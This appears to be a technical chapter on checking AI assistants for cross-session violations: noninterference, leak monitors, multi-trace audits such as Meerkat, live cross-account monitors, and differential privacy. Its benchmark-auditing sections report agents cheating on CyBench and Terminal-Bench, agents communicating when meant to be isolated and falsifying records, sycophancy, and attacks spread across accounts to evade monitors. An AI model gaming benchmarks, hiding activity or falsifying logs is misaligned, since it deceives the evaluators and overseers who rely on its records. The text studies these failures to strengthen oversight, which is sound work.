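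The formula expresses *observational determinism*, a strict form of noninterference. For deterministic systems that accept any input, the two are equivalent. But most language models choose their words partly at random, so Alice may get two different answers even if Bob's data never change. A looser requirement called *noninference* allows for this. Finkbeiner (2023), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, writes it as

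∀π. ∃π′. G (¬h<sub>π′</sub> ∧ (l<sub>π</sub> ↔ l<sub>π′</sub>) ∧ (o<sub>π</sub> ↔ o<sub>π′</sub>)).

∃π′ means "there is some trace π′", G means "at every step", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ↔ means "has the same value as". Bob's data is the secret input h, and setting h to false stands for replacing it with a dummy. Alice's input is l and her output is o. The formula requires that for every session there is a possible session where Bob's data is replaced with a dummy and Alice sends and receives exactly the same things.

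Noninference is too loose for an assistant. Suppose an assistant gives Bob's real address to Alice 99% of the time, and would name the same address by chance once in a billion sessions if Bob's record were empty. The same output is then possible without Bob's data, so the assistant satisfies noninference. Clarkson and Schneider also define probabilistic noninterference, which requires every output to have the same probability whatever the secret is. That is the right requirement for a language model, but it is much harder to check.

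### Running two copies side by side

*Self-composition* lets engineers prove noninterference using the good methods they already have for ordinary safety properties. They treat two copies of the system as one larger system. Each state of the larger system is a pair of states, one from each copy.

Suppose an assistant caches its answers and looks them up by the text of the question alone. Consider two copies of this assistant that contain the same records for Alice, but list Bob's address as Mill Lane in one copy and Oak Street in the other. Bob asks for his address, and then Alice asks the same question in the same words. She gets Mill Lane from the first copy and Oak Street from the second, which violates the ordinary safety property "both copies have given Alice the same outputs". If the engineers store answers by customer and question together, both copies give Alice her own address.

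They can use the invariance argument from the previous section to prove that the repaired version is always safe. Everything Alice can see is equal in the two copies at the start, and they show that no permitted step makes it unequal. Clarkson and Schneider prove that the same method works for every k-safety requirement. A system satisfies the requirement exactly when k copies of it, run side by side, satisfy a corresponding safety property, which their proof shows how to construct.

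The main difficulty is the number of combinations to check. A system with a million states has a trillion pairs of states, and three copies would have 10<sup>18</sup> combinations. Nobody can check a large language model this way, but it may not be necessary. A model that receives the same text and the same random numbers in both copies should produce the same answer, regardless of its internal workings, so the proof only has to cover the ordinary code around the model, such as the cache, the router and the database queries. However, the answers may differ if a server processes several customers' requests in one batch, because the other requests can slightly change how it rounds numbers. That can change the wording of Alice's answer without revealing anything about Bob.

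### Watching sessions as they arrive

An operator who can't prove noninterference in advance can try to monitor it. Finkbeiner and colleagues distinguish two main ways of feeding traces to a monitor. In *parallel monitoring*, the number of traces is known at the start and the monitor reads them together, one step of every trace at a time. This suits a test in which engineers start several copies of a system with different secrets. In *sequential monitoring*, traces arrive one after another, possibly without limit. This suits an assistant's sessions, because the company doesn't know in advance how many there will be and can't wait for the last one before checking them.

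A simple sequential monitor stores every trace and compares each new one with all of them, in both orders, so after a million sessions the next one needs two million comparisons. Observational determinism is symmetric, so one order is enough. Traces that begin identically can also share storage. The monitor still has to remember the outputs for every distinct input it has seen. It could keep one trace and compare every other trace with it if the rule were simpler, such as "everybody receives the same answer". But suppose sessions 1 and 3 have the same input and session 2 has a different one. Session 2 is compatible with both, but sessions 1 and 3 may still contradict each other, and a monitor that kept only session 2 would miss this.

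Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that a monitor can never confirm a nontrivial "for all traces" requirement from a finite number of traces if more may follow. It can only refute the requirement. For noninference, it usually can't refute it either, because a session's missing counterpart might still appear later. If the number of traces has a fixed limit, the monitor can give a verdict when it reaches that limit.

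Blocking or correcting a bad output before the customer sees it is harder still. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for the parallel case but shows that the sequential problem is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can solve every instance. It does give algorithms for restricted versions, such as those limited to safety properties.

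For an assistant, the biggest problem is that matching pairs hardly ever occur. A passive monitor has to wait for Alice to send exactly the same messages with exactly the same records after Bob's data have changed. In *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025) let the monitor construct the traces it lacks, using functions from the specification. They show when this substitution is sound. Constructing traces also makes it possible to monitor some requirements that include "there is some trace". An assistant's operator can make the comparison more directly by running Alice's request again with Bob's data changed.

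### What one transcript can show

Rerunning requests takes a lot of compute, so it helps to know how well a monitor can detect leaks without doing so. Some leaks leave clues. If Alice asks for her delivery address and the assistant answers "O+", a blood group, something has clearly gone wrong. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) measures how well language models use such clues when they act as monitors.

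Let P₀ be the probability distribution of transcripts from clean sessions and P₁ the distribution from sessions with a leak. A monitor reads one transcript and approves or blocks it. Its *balanced accuracy* is the average of two rates, the share of clean transcripts it approves and the share of leaks it blocks. If A is the set of transcripts it approves, these rates are P₀(A) and 1 − P₁(A), so the balanced accuracy is

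½ + ½ [P₀(A) − P₁(A)].

The *total variation distance*, written TV, is the largest value that P₀(A) − P₁(A) can take for any set A. No monitor of single transcripts can therefore have a balanced accuracy above

½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁).

If the two distributions are identical, TV is 0 and every monitor scores 50%, the same as a coin toss. If they have no transcript in common, TV is 1 and a perfect monitor is possible. Xu acknowledges that the bound is a classical result. The paper's contribution is a test in which the distance is known exactly.

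The test has 40 personal fields, such as a delivery address, each with a list of four interchangeable values. For each session, a program draws two different values from one list and randomly assigns one to the customer and the other to a stranger. A clean answer shows the customer's value and a leak shows the stranger's. Every value is equally likely in both cases, so TV is 0. To make leaks easier to see, the program takes the stranger's value from a different field's list with probability λ, which makes TV exactly λ. A 20-line program that checks whether a value is on the right list reaches the bound at every λ.

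Nine language models, ranging from the small open model Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, did much worse than the short program. When TV was 0, they all scored about 50%, which is the best possible. When TV was 1, the short program scored 100%, while the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. The more capable models showed no clear advantage, although nine models are too few to detect anything but a large one.

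Xu then added one instruction, to check whether the value was the right kind for the field, and the average of the seven models in this comparison rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. When TV was 0, the instruction made no difference, as the theorem requires. So most of the shortfall came from models not making a check they could make. That's encouraging for this kind of leak, but someone has to know in advance what the monitor should look for.

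A monitor can't always use the difference, even when TV is high. In another version of the test, leaks showed a particular value from the correct field's own list. TV was again 1, but only someone who knew which value the program had picked could use the difference, and the models scored 49.8%.

Anyone who builds a similar benchmark could repeat a mistake in this one's first version. Xu wrote the pairs of values by hand, and two language models classified all 40 fields as impossible to judge from one transcript. But the stranger's value was the larger or later one in 25 of the 28 pairs where such a comparison made sense. If the two directions were equally likely, a result this lopsided would occur about 3 times in 100,000. Fixing the imbalance overturned three of the paper's findings, including a claim that models with access to the true record reach 90%.

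### An imagined second run and a real one

The next experiment varied what the monitor received and whether it got a rule for comparing two runs, which was to block if the stated value differs and approve if it is the same. The numbers are average balanced accuracy when TV is 0.

| What the monitor received | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4%, after imagining a second run |
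| The transcript and a real second run with other customers' data changed | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The transcript and the customer's true stored value (six models) | 68.2% | 100.0% |

Imagining the second run couldn't have helped the monitor, because it bases the imagined run on the transcript it already has. Its verdict still depends on one transcript, so the bound still applies. The models mostly repeated the value they had just read, and their imagined value matched the real second run only 1.2% of the time. Xu also let them reply that they couldn't verify the answer, which was the only correct reply, and they did so 12.6% of the time. When they didn't, some models approved nearly everything, such as Llama-3.1-8B, which let through 98% of leaks, and others blocked most clean sessions.

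Comparing the answer with a stored record gives the best result and takes less compute than a second run, but it works only when the answer states something the company has on file. If Alice asks for a summary of her recent complaints, the company has no correct summary on file, so the answer can only be compared with a second run.

### How many replays, and what to compare

With a deterministic system, a single replay that gives a different answer proves a leak. If the assistant's wording is random and it could give any of its possible answers with or without a leak, no number of replays can prove a leak with certainty, and noninterference is no longer k-safety for any k. Replays then provide only statistical evidence. Xu proves that detecting a difference of ε between the two distributions of answers takes on the order of 1/ε² replays under each condition.

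Suppose the assistant answers "yes" to a question half the time, but 51% of the time if Bob's record has a particular value. Detecting that one-point difference reliably takes tens of thousands of replays, for the same reason that estimating a harm rate precisely takes large samples. But if 1% of the answers contain an address that never appears in clean runs, about 300 replays give a 95% chance of seeing it.

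The monitor needs few replays if it ignores the wording and compares only the value Alice asked for. In Xu's test, the stranger's value comes from a list of four, so two runs agree by chance a quarter of the time and four runs agree one time in 64. The best possible scores are therefore 87.5% with two runs and 99.2% with four, and the models came within a percentage point of both.

But a monitor that compares one value misses leaks elsewhere in the answer. The assistant may give Alice her own address and then mention Bob's appointment. When Xu added a second detail like this, comparing only the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks in that value and 1.4% of leaks in the other detail, and it flagged 0.9% of clean sessions. Telling the models to block on any difference raised detection of leaks in the other detail to 90.4%, but it also flagged 75.7% of clean sessions.

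A formula explains why better instructions don't remove this trade-off. Suppose a leak is equally likely to appear in any of m parts of the answer, and each part changes harmlessly between runs with probability q. A monitor that compares s of the parts has a balanced accuracy of

½ [1 + (s/m)(1 − q)<sup>s</sup>].

With ten parts that each change 10% of the time, comparing all of them gives 67% accuracy and flags 65% of clean sessions. With a hundred such parts, no choice of s gives more than about 52%. If q falls to 0.1%, comparing all hundred parts gives 95%. The operator should work on reducing q, for example by comparing facts instead of sentences. The formula assumes that the parts vary independently, which is doubtful for text because one change of wording often leads to others.

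Checking the facts in answers can't catch every leak. *Model Checking Timed Hyperproperties in Discrete-time Systems*, by Bonakdarpour, Prabhakar and Sánchez, gives the example of a program that writes 1 to a public variable, repeats a loop as many times as a secret number requires, and then writes 2. The public outputs are always 1 and 2, but the delay between them reveals the secret. To find such a leak, a monitor has to compare response times, which also vary for many harmless reasons.

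Balanced accuracy also does not account for how rare leaks are. Suppose a billion conversations a day contain 1,000 leaks, all in the requested value. At the rates in the test, the narrow comparison would catch about 997 of them and flag nine million clean conversations, so about one flag in 9,000 would be real. Those false alarms arose because language models did the comparing, and a few lines of code that compare the two values exactly would avoid most of them. An operator could also replay only 1% of the conversations. That would miss about 990 leaks a day, but the ten or so it caught would be enough to show that the cache has a fault.

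### Does the method carry over?

Xu repeated the experiment for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses. Avoiding it is also a requirement on two runs, because an honest verdict on a claim should stay the same if the user's stated opinion is reversed. Xu kept only transcripts in which the verdict matched the user's opinion, so honest and sycophantic ones looked identical. The models scored 49.6% with one transcript and 50.2% with an imagined second run.

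Giving the models a real second run and the rule raised the average to 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o-mini, which scored in the high nineties on leaks, scored 50% here, and GPT-4o fell from 99% to 89% when it received the rule. The limit on single transcripts carries over because it is a theorem, but an operator has to test again, for each requirement, whether a particular model can make the comparison.

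The results on leaks held up in a more realistic setting. Xu took the code that a production server uses to label its cached text, found two inputs that received the same label, and had the server deliver one customer's value to another. The average was 51.0% with one transcript and 92.6% with a second run and the rule. An appendix gives 91.1% for a version in which the second run used the repaired server. In simulated agent sessions of up to 64 turns, two of the seven models lost up to 39 points as the sessions grew longer.

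Apart from the server test, the data are synthetic, and most of the sessions are two lines long. The strongest models tested, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are from 2024 and 2025, so the scores may not reflect how well current models do. The paper has a single author. Adding one sentence closed 61% of the gap between the models and the bound, so other wordings might also change the averages. These limitations don't affect the theorems or the need for a second run.

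Replay also has practical limits. Only the operator can rerun a request with other customers' data changed. For an agent that sends emails or pays refunds, the rerun must happen in a copy of the system where those actions have no effect. If the system behaves differently in that copy, or can detect that it is being tested, the comparison may find no difference even though the real service leaks data.

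## Searching thousands of agent episodes for violations no single one shows

Replaying a request works when an auditor knows which episode to doubt and what to compare. Often the auditor has only stored traces and a rule in ordinary language. Suppose a pharmacy tells its assistant never to leave a patient taking medicines that are dangerous together. A patient asks about a sore knee, and the assistant suggests ibuprofen. Later, in a separate episode, the same patient asks about a new prescription for warfarin, a blood thinner, and the assistant correctly explains how to take it. Each answer is sensible on its own, but the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. A reviewer who reads the traces one at a time will probably approve both.

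Other faults become clear only across many episodes. In a guide for developers of multi-agent systems, OpenAI gives the example of a specialist agent that misses the same signal in many runs, and recommends looking for recurring behaviour across all traces. People can also divide harmful work among several episodes so that no single one looks harmful.

### Witness sets

*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2026) defines this problem. It starts from a repository of traces R = {t₁, …, t<sub>n</sub>} and a rule φ in natural language. A *witness set* W is a subset of R whose combined evidence shows a violation of φ. In the pharmacy example, W contains the Monday and Thursday traces. Ideally the auditor would list every witness set, but in practice it gives a verdict on the whole repository and a score s(t) for each trace t, which estimates how likely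 t is to belong to at least one witness set.

The definition of a witness set also needs to require that removing any trace would leave the evidence incomplete. Otherwise, if two traces together show a violation, the same two plus any third would also count as a witness set. Every trace in the repository would then belong to some witness set and get the top score.

Unlike in k-safety, the number of traces in a violation is not fixed, and no formula defines a violation. Two drugs can break the pharmacy's rule, and so can three sedatives that are tolerable in pairs. Somebody also has to judge what "dangerous together" means. Even an auditor who knew how many traces to look for could not try every combination, because a repository of 600 traces contains about 63 trillion sets of six.

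A witness set is also weaker evidence than a violation of a hypersafety requirement, which no later trace can undo. If the assistant told the patient on Friday to stop taking the ibuprofen, an auditor might judge the week differently. If the log had merged two patients with the same name, there would be no violation. Finding no witness set also proves little because, as Stein and colleagues point out, the repository is only a sample of what the system can do.

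### How Meerkat searches

Their system, Meerkat, uses a language model as the auditor and organises the traces beforehand. It works in five steps:

1. An embedding model turns each trace into a list of numbers. Traces with similar content get similar lists.
2. A clustering program puts similar traces into groups, and similar groups into larger groups.
3. Meerkat writes a prompt that contains the rule, and places the traces and the map of the groups in a folder. The folder may also hold a first score for each trace from an ordinary monitor that reads them one at a time.
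4. An AI agent searches the folder. Its instructions are to scan broadly, pick suspicious groups, read some of their traces closely and compare them with normal ones. It must recheck any witness set it proposes, and it must treat the groups as a guide to where to look and not as proof.
5. The agent returns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive, a score for the repository and revised scores for individual traces. It may lower a trace's first score only if it has concrete evidence that the trace is innocent.

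This procedure isn't specific to one kind of violation, so an auditor can change the rule without rebuilding the system. The weak point is the second step. A question about a sore knee and one about a blood thinner may end up in distant groups, and then nothing on the map would prompt the agent to compare them.

### Finding six traces among 600

For the hardest tests, Stein and colleagues used 50 repositories on cybersecurity and 50 on biology. Each contains six related traces that together amount to misuse, and either 120 or 600 harmless ones. The researchers compared Meerkat with four other methods. One is a monitor that scores each trace separately, and another is a Bayesian monitor that adjusts those scores according to how much misuse the repository seems to contain and how tightly the traces cluster. The third is an agent that searches the same traces without the clusters. The fourth,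 which keeps a buffer of suspicious traces, never performed best.

They measured success by *average precision*. You sort the traces by score and read down the list. Each time you reach one of the six, you note what fraction of the traces read so far are among the six, and then you average the six fractions. A perfect ranking gets 1. In a repository of 600, uninformative scores get between 0.01 and 0.02, depending on how you treat ties. The table gives average precision for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4-mini. A dash means the paper reports no result.

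| Repository and model | Meerkat | Agent without clusters | One trace at a time | Bayesian monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, 120 traces, Qwen3.5 | 0.837 | 0.632 | 0.125 | 0.243 |
| Cyber, 120 traces, GPT-5.4-mini | 0.445 | 0.842 | 0.199 | 0.332 |
| Cyber, 600 traces, Qwen3.5 | 0.098 | 0.456 | 0.011 | 0.081 |
| Cyber, 600 traces, GPT-5.4-mini | 0.297 | 0.136 | – | 0.053 |
| Biology, 120 traces, Qwen3.5 | 0.593 | 0.572 | 0.054 | 0.176 |
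| Biology, 120 traces, GPT-5.4-mini | 0.100 | 0.050 | – | 0.246 |
| Biology, 600 traces, Qwen3.5 | 0.142 | 0.138 | 0.012 | 0.040 |
| Biology, 600 traces, GPT-5.4-mini | 0.015 | 0.010 | – | 0.020 |

Reading one trace at a time fails in the large repositories, where it scores 0.011 and 0.012, no better than guessing. Meerkat beats this method in all five comparisons the paper reports. So some information about the violation lies in the relations between traces, and a language model can use it.

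Meerkat's scores are low in the large repositories, though. An average precision of 0.142 is about what you would get if every seventh trace on the list were a real violation, so you would have to read 42 traces to find all six. With Qwen3.5, its average precision on cybersecurity falls from 0.837 to 0.098 as the number of harmless traces grows from 114 to 594. The agent without clusters falls much less, from 0.632 to 0.456, so the clusters seem to have misled the search in that setting.

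The paper claims that Meerkat outperforms monitors and plain agents "in all evaluation settings", but in its own table Meerkat loses to its best rival in four of the eight rows. Its lead on the large biology repositories with Qwen3.5 is also far smaller than the margin of error. One of the results against Meerkat is doubtful too, because the paper reports the plain agent's 0.842 with no spread, which suggests that it is based on very few cases. The evidence for reading traces jointly is much better than the evidence for Meerkat's particular method of doing so.

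Meerkat does better with more computing time. Stein and colleagues ran it with the larger GPT-5.4 on a large cybersecurity case, ten times at each of four effort levels. They counted a run as a success if a randomly chosen member of the witness set was more likely than not to rank above a randomly chosen harmless trace. The success rate rose from 10% to 50% as the model used 13 times as many reasoning tokens. A random ranking would also succeed half the time, but in most of the successful runs that probability was at least 0.65, which a random ranking reaches only about one time in ten.

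Every misuse repository in the test contained a witness set, so the results don't show how often Meerkat would report misuse where there was none. Another test covered agents that cheat at programming tasks, and half of its repositories were clean. There a simpler method was better than Meerkat at telling clean repositories from the others in all eight comparisons, although Meerkat was often better at picking out the traces that contained cheating. Single traces usually show this kind of cheating. When the researchers deliberately tried to evade Meerkat with full knowledge of the system, its average precision on ten cases fell from 0.10 to 0.01.

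### Cheating in benchmark records

Stein and colleagues also ran Meerkat on real records, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as its agent. In 464 successful runs by 19 models on CyBench, a set of 40 security puzzles for testing AI agents, the audit found 16 (3.4%) in which the model had looked up a published solution instead of solving the puzzle. People checked the flagged runs by hand and cleared nine others that the pipeline had wrongly marked as cheating.

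An auditor who read 20 of the 464 runs at random would have had about an even chance of seeing none of the 16 cases of cheating. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives two reasons for using AI tools to read transcripts: people are too slow to read them all, and spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour. Stein and colleagues describe cheating on CyBench as about four times more prevalent than earlier work had estimated. They are comparing their 16 cases with the four that CAISI had reported from a controlled study of two models, so the figure is a ratio of counts, not rates. NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, had warned in its report on the earlier audit that its tool might have missed some cases.

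None of the 16 required reading several traces together, because each trace contains the whole violation. Scoring each trace separately is enough to catch such violations. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long programming tasks, audited 1,300 runs this way. A language model gave each run a suspicion score, from 0 for honest work to 0.85 or more for a submission that deliberately bypasses the checker.

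Finding the violation in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents on command-line tasks, depended more on comparing runs. In March 2026 the top entry on its leaderboard was ForgeCode, a program that runs Claude Opus 4.6, with a pass rate of 81.8%. Meerkat read ForgeCode's 364 successful runs and found that on two tasks the agent had taken the answer from an instruction file that was not part of the benchmark. For one of these tasks, the file's contents don't appear in the traces, but in all five successful runs of that task the agent skipped the required analysis, referred to the "guidelines" and wrote down exactly the right result. A lucky shortcut might explain one such run, but it is hard to explain all five that way.

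Stein and colleagues confirmed nine cheating runs by ForgeCode. If those nine count as failures, its pass rate drops to about 79.8%. They also report a pass rate of 71.7%, which would move ForgeCode from first place on the leaderboard to fourteenth. To get that figure, they took the 110 runs, out of 364, that mention the file and substituted the results of another program that uses the same model. But in many of those runs the file seems to have held only ordinary advice, such as how to install software, so 71.7% estimates the score without the file rather than the score after removing proven cheating.

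The two accounts also differ. Stein and colleagues call it developer cheating and say that the program covertly supplied the answers. The Terminal-Bench team says that ForgeCode's agent builds the file itself at the start of a run, and that in multiple instances it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in the file. One file quoted in the paper mentions an earlier failed run and gives the expected answer, but the files are unpublished, and the traces aren't enough to determine who wrote them. The team set the affected runs' scores to zero and plans to run an AI judge over all passing runs in future submissions. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, who found defects in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks (*Benchmarks as Software*), have since released a corrected version, 2.1.

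Results also depended on which model read the traces. Claude Opus 4.6 found both patterns with one false alarm. GPT-5.4 found one pattern with three false alarms, and GPT-5.4-mini found neither and raised four false alarms. Many of the traces were cut short or summarised, and people reviewed only some of the suspicious ones, so there may have been more to find.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an idea of what a joint audit costs when the traces are long. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents communicated with each other during a test, though they were supposed to be isolated. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They used about $400,000 of computing credits, which also paid for experiments, and had to delegate much of the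 analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". Their data was missing a small fraction of the activity, and in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record, which is a problem for any audit that relies on its traces being accurate.

### Catching it while it happens

An audit after the fact can spend days reading everything, but the harm may be done by then. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that works live across accounts. It scores each request as it arrives, links it to related requests from other users, and occasionally has a language model read a group of them together before allowing or refusing the latest one. Brown, Hassani and Wong worked on both papers, so the two are not independent.

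They mixed simulated cyberattacks, each spread over several accounts, with harmless traffic and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any part of it. These are the results against a standard monitor that reads one conversation at a time:

| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the harmful | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
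| 10 times the harmful | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 times the harmful | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times the harmful | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |

At the larger scale, Brown and colleagues could also set their monitor to catch 85% of attacks while refusing 4.3% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor had to refuse 9% to catch as many. At the 85% setting, the slowest detections came after about 25 of the attacker's steps instead of 37. About 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the standard monitor, because the language model rarely reads groups.

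The gain is modest, and Brown and colleagues say that the monitor "helps to catch but does not solve" the problem. It works only when related requests keep recurring, and a determined attacker can still complete part of a task. Brown and colleagues also say that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic becomes very large, although in the table it is about ten percentage points at both scales. Real services have far more harmless traffic than either scale in the table. At a billion conversations a day, refusing 1.47% of the harmless ones would mean about 15 million wrong refusals. One example in the experiment has 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones, so the same rate would mean about 400 wrong refusals, more than the total number of harmful conversations.

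These figures can't be compared directly with Meerkat's because the measures and data are different. Live monitoring also has a limit that auditing a full log doesn't, because a monitor can't identify a request as part of a witness set until enough of the set has arrived. If six traces are necessary to show a violation, a monitor that waits for proof can refuse the sixth but will have let the other five through. To act sooner, it must refuse requests on partial evidence, which is why more sensitive settings turn away more innocent people. An auditor with the full log can wait for the whole set and doesn't have to refuse anybody.

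### The objection to reading across users

Both methods examine conversations from different people together, which those people may not expect or want. Stein and colleagues note that logs contain sensitive information, and that someone with access could work out which requests came from the same person and identify users who thought they were anonymous, which could enable surveillance. In response, they assume anonymised logs, strict access controls and rules about what auditors disclose.

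Anonymising the logs gives only limited privacy, because the search has to connect traces. The pharmacy's auditor has to know that Monday's customer and Thursday's are the same person, so the log needs at least a stable code for each customer. Separate conversations under that code may mention the customer's street, employer and illness, which together may identify the customer without a name.

Access controls are a better answer, but they have to cover the rules as well as the logs. Because Meerkat accepts any rule written in plain language, someone who can search a company's conversations for dangerous combinations of medicines can also search them for employees who are planning a strike. An operator that wants its users' trust would need to limit who may write rules and keep a record of every search for an outsider to check.

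Joint monitoring reduces privacy somewhat even when a company already monitors every conversation, though its defenders can fairly argue that reading a few conversations together adds little intrusion. Brown and colleagues' monitor sends only a small share of requests to the language model that reads across accounts, but it links every request to a group and keeps the suspicious ones from many users. Joint reading also gives companies a reason to store conversations for longer, since deleting logs after 30 days would hide any violation whose evidence is spread over two months.

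Audits of benchmark runs and a developer's own tests avoid the privacy objection because those records contain no private conversations. The real violations Meerkat found all came from records of this kind. Statistics that show how people use a service without exposing any one conversation are also safer for users, but an auditor can't use them to identify the few traces to read.

How much intrusion is acceptable depends partly on accuracy, because each false lead means somebody reads a private conversation. If one in seven traces on Meerkat's list is a real find, a reviewer who collects all six members of a witness set will also have read 36 unrelated conversations. Live monitoring creates a different problem for people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. Brown and colleagues warn in their monitor's instructions that its policy can block legitimate defensive security work and may cause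 harm by doing so.

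## Differential privacy: adding up small leaks

Like the pharmacy's linked conversations, tables of official statistics can identify people when combined, even if each table is harmless alone. Computer scientists have a good answer in *differential privacy*. It provides a guarantee for one release of data and a proven rule for what many releases can reveal together.

### Rebuilding a database from inexact answers

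Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, studied a database that counts the people with some condition in any group you name. The operator makes every answer slightly wrong to protect those people, but small errors don't help much if the database answers enough questions.

A simple version of the argument uses 1,000 patients, each with or without a disease, and published counts of the ill people in any group, each off by at most 10. An attacker collects the counts for every possible group and looks for a list of 1,000 diagnoses that fits all of them to within 10. At least one list fits, because the true one does. A list that fits may still mark some healthy people as ill. The true count for that group is 0, so the published count is at most 10. The list marks everyone in the group as ill and must match the published count to within 10, so the group has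 at most 20 people. The same reasoning limits the ill people marked as healthy to 20, so the list is wrong about at most 40 of the 1,000 patients.

Nobody can ask about every group, because 1,000 people form about 10<sup>301</sup> of them. But Dinur and Nissim showed that a manageable number of randomly chosen groups is enough if the errors stay well below the square root of the number of people, which is about 32 here. A textbook by Dwork and Roth stated this as a law, which *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

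### What the guarantee promises

The definition of differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in 2006, followed directly from this discovery. It limits how much one person's record can change what gets published. A program M, which makes some random choices, is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases x and x′ that differ in one person's record and for any set S of possible outputs,

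P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P[M(x′) ∈ S].

Whatever the program publishes, it would have been nearly as likely to publish the same thing if your record had been different. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the two probabilities can differ. If ε is 0.1, they differ by a factor of at most 1.105. If ε is 1, the limit is about 2.7, and if ε is 10, it is about 22,000, which is a weak guarantee.

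Differential privacy is a hyperproperty because its definition compares a run on x with a run on x′. Nobody can tell from a published table alone whether the program that produced it was differentially private. When ε is 0, every output must be equally likely in both runs. This is probabilistic noninterference, which a shop's assistant would need to keep Bob's data out of Alice's answers. Differential privacy relaxes this requirement by an amount that ε sets, because a statistic that doesn't depend on anybody's record is useless.

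The usual way to publish a count with differential privacy is to add random noise with an average size of 1/ε. Suppose a hospital has 40 patients with a disease, or 41 if Alice has it too, and an attacker knows everything except her diagnosis. At an ε of 0.1, the published count is off by 10 on average, and an attacker who sees it can guess her diagnosis correctly about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. No attacker can do better than e<sup>ε</sup>/(1 + e<sup>ε</sup>), or 52.5%, whatever they know and however much computing power they have.

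### A thousand answers

If the hospital answers the same question 1,000 times, with fresh noise each time, the average of the answers will typically be within half a patient of the truth. The attacker who uses that average guesses Alice's diagnosis correctly about 87% of the time.

Under *basic composition*, releases that are differentially private with parameters ε₁, ε₂ and so on are together differentially private with a total ε of ε₁ + ε₂ + …. The parameters add because the probabilities of successive answers multiply, and so do the factors that compare them. For a thousand releases with ε = 0.1, the factors of e<sup>0.1</sup> multiply to e<sup>100</sup>, so the total ε is 100. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) explains that the bound gets no worse if each release depends on earlier answers, so the attacker need not fix the questions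 in advance. According to *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013), the full sum is exact in some cases, so no smaller total holds in general without weakening the guarantee.

*Advanced composition* gives up certainty. It allows a small chance δ that the guarantee fails, and in return the total grows more slowly. In the form that *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) gives, k releases that each cost ε have a total cost of

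√(2k ln(1/δ)) × ε + kε(e<sup>ε</sup> − 1).

For 1,000 answers at 0.1 each and a δ of one in a million, the first part is 16.6 and the second is 10.5, so the total is about 27 instead of 100.

Noise keeps the total privacy loss down. Each answer can shift the attacker's odds by a factor of at most e<sup>0.1</sup>, but it may shift them away from the truth, and over 1,000 answers most of the shifts cancel. This leaves a slow drift towards the truth, plus some random variation. The total reaches 100 only if every answer favours the attacker, which is far less likely than the one-in-a-million chance that δ allows.

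With fewer than about 35 answers at this privacy loss per answer, addition gives a smaller total than the advanced formula. The advanced formula never helps if the privacy loss per answer is more than about 0.69, because its second term alone is larger than the plain sum.

A more precise way of adding up the leaks can lower the total further without changing any answers. The US Census Bureau used a variant of the definition, explained in the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), that measures the gap between the two runs by a quantity called ρ (rho). Values of ρ also add. An answer with an ε of 0.1 has a ρ of at most 0.005, so 1,000 of them have a total ρ of at most 5, which converts to an ε of about 21.6 at the same δ. The exact figure is about 19. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) covers programs that meet several privacy guarantees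 at once, and describes how Ghazi and colleagues got tighter totals by also limiting the total variation distance, the same measure that caps a leak monitor's accuracy.

Even so, 1,000 answers at 0.1 each are not safe, because a total of 27 still allows a factor of about 600 billion. The formulas are more useful for working back from a chosen total to a value for each answer. If the hospital wants 1,000 answers for a total of 1, addition gives each answer 0.001 and an average error of 1,000 patients. Advanced composition gives each answer about 0.0058, which cuts the average error to about 170. That error would be fine for a national health service, but it would ruin a small hospital's statistics.

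### The ledger

An operator can use a *privacy ledger* to enforce the total limit as questions arrive. The operator subtracts each answer's privacy loss from a fixed budget, like the refund agent's $10,000, and refuses any question that would exceed what remains. With a budget of 1 and a loss of 0.1 per answer, the hospital answers ten questions and refuses the eleventh, even if it is important and looks harmless. A researcher could instead get twenty answers at a loss of 0.05 each, but the errors would be twice as large.

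The method suits privacy far better than refunds, because the operator knows how much an answer can leak before giving it. That limit depends only on the noise, so the hospital doesn't have to predict who will read the answer or what else they know. It also doesn't have to add a separate leak for every number. Alice's diagnosis affects only her own ward's count, so a table of twenty wards reveals no more about it than one count does.

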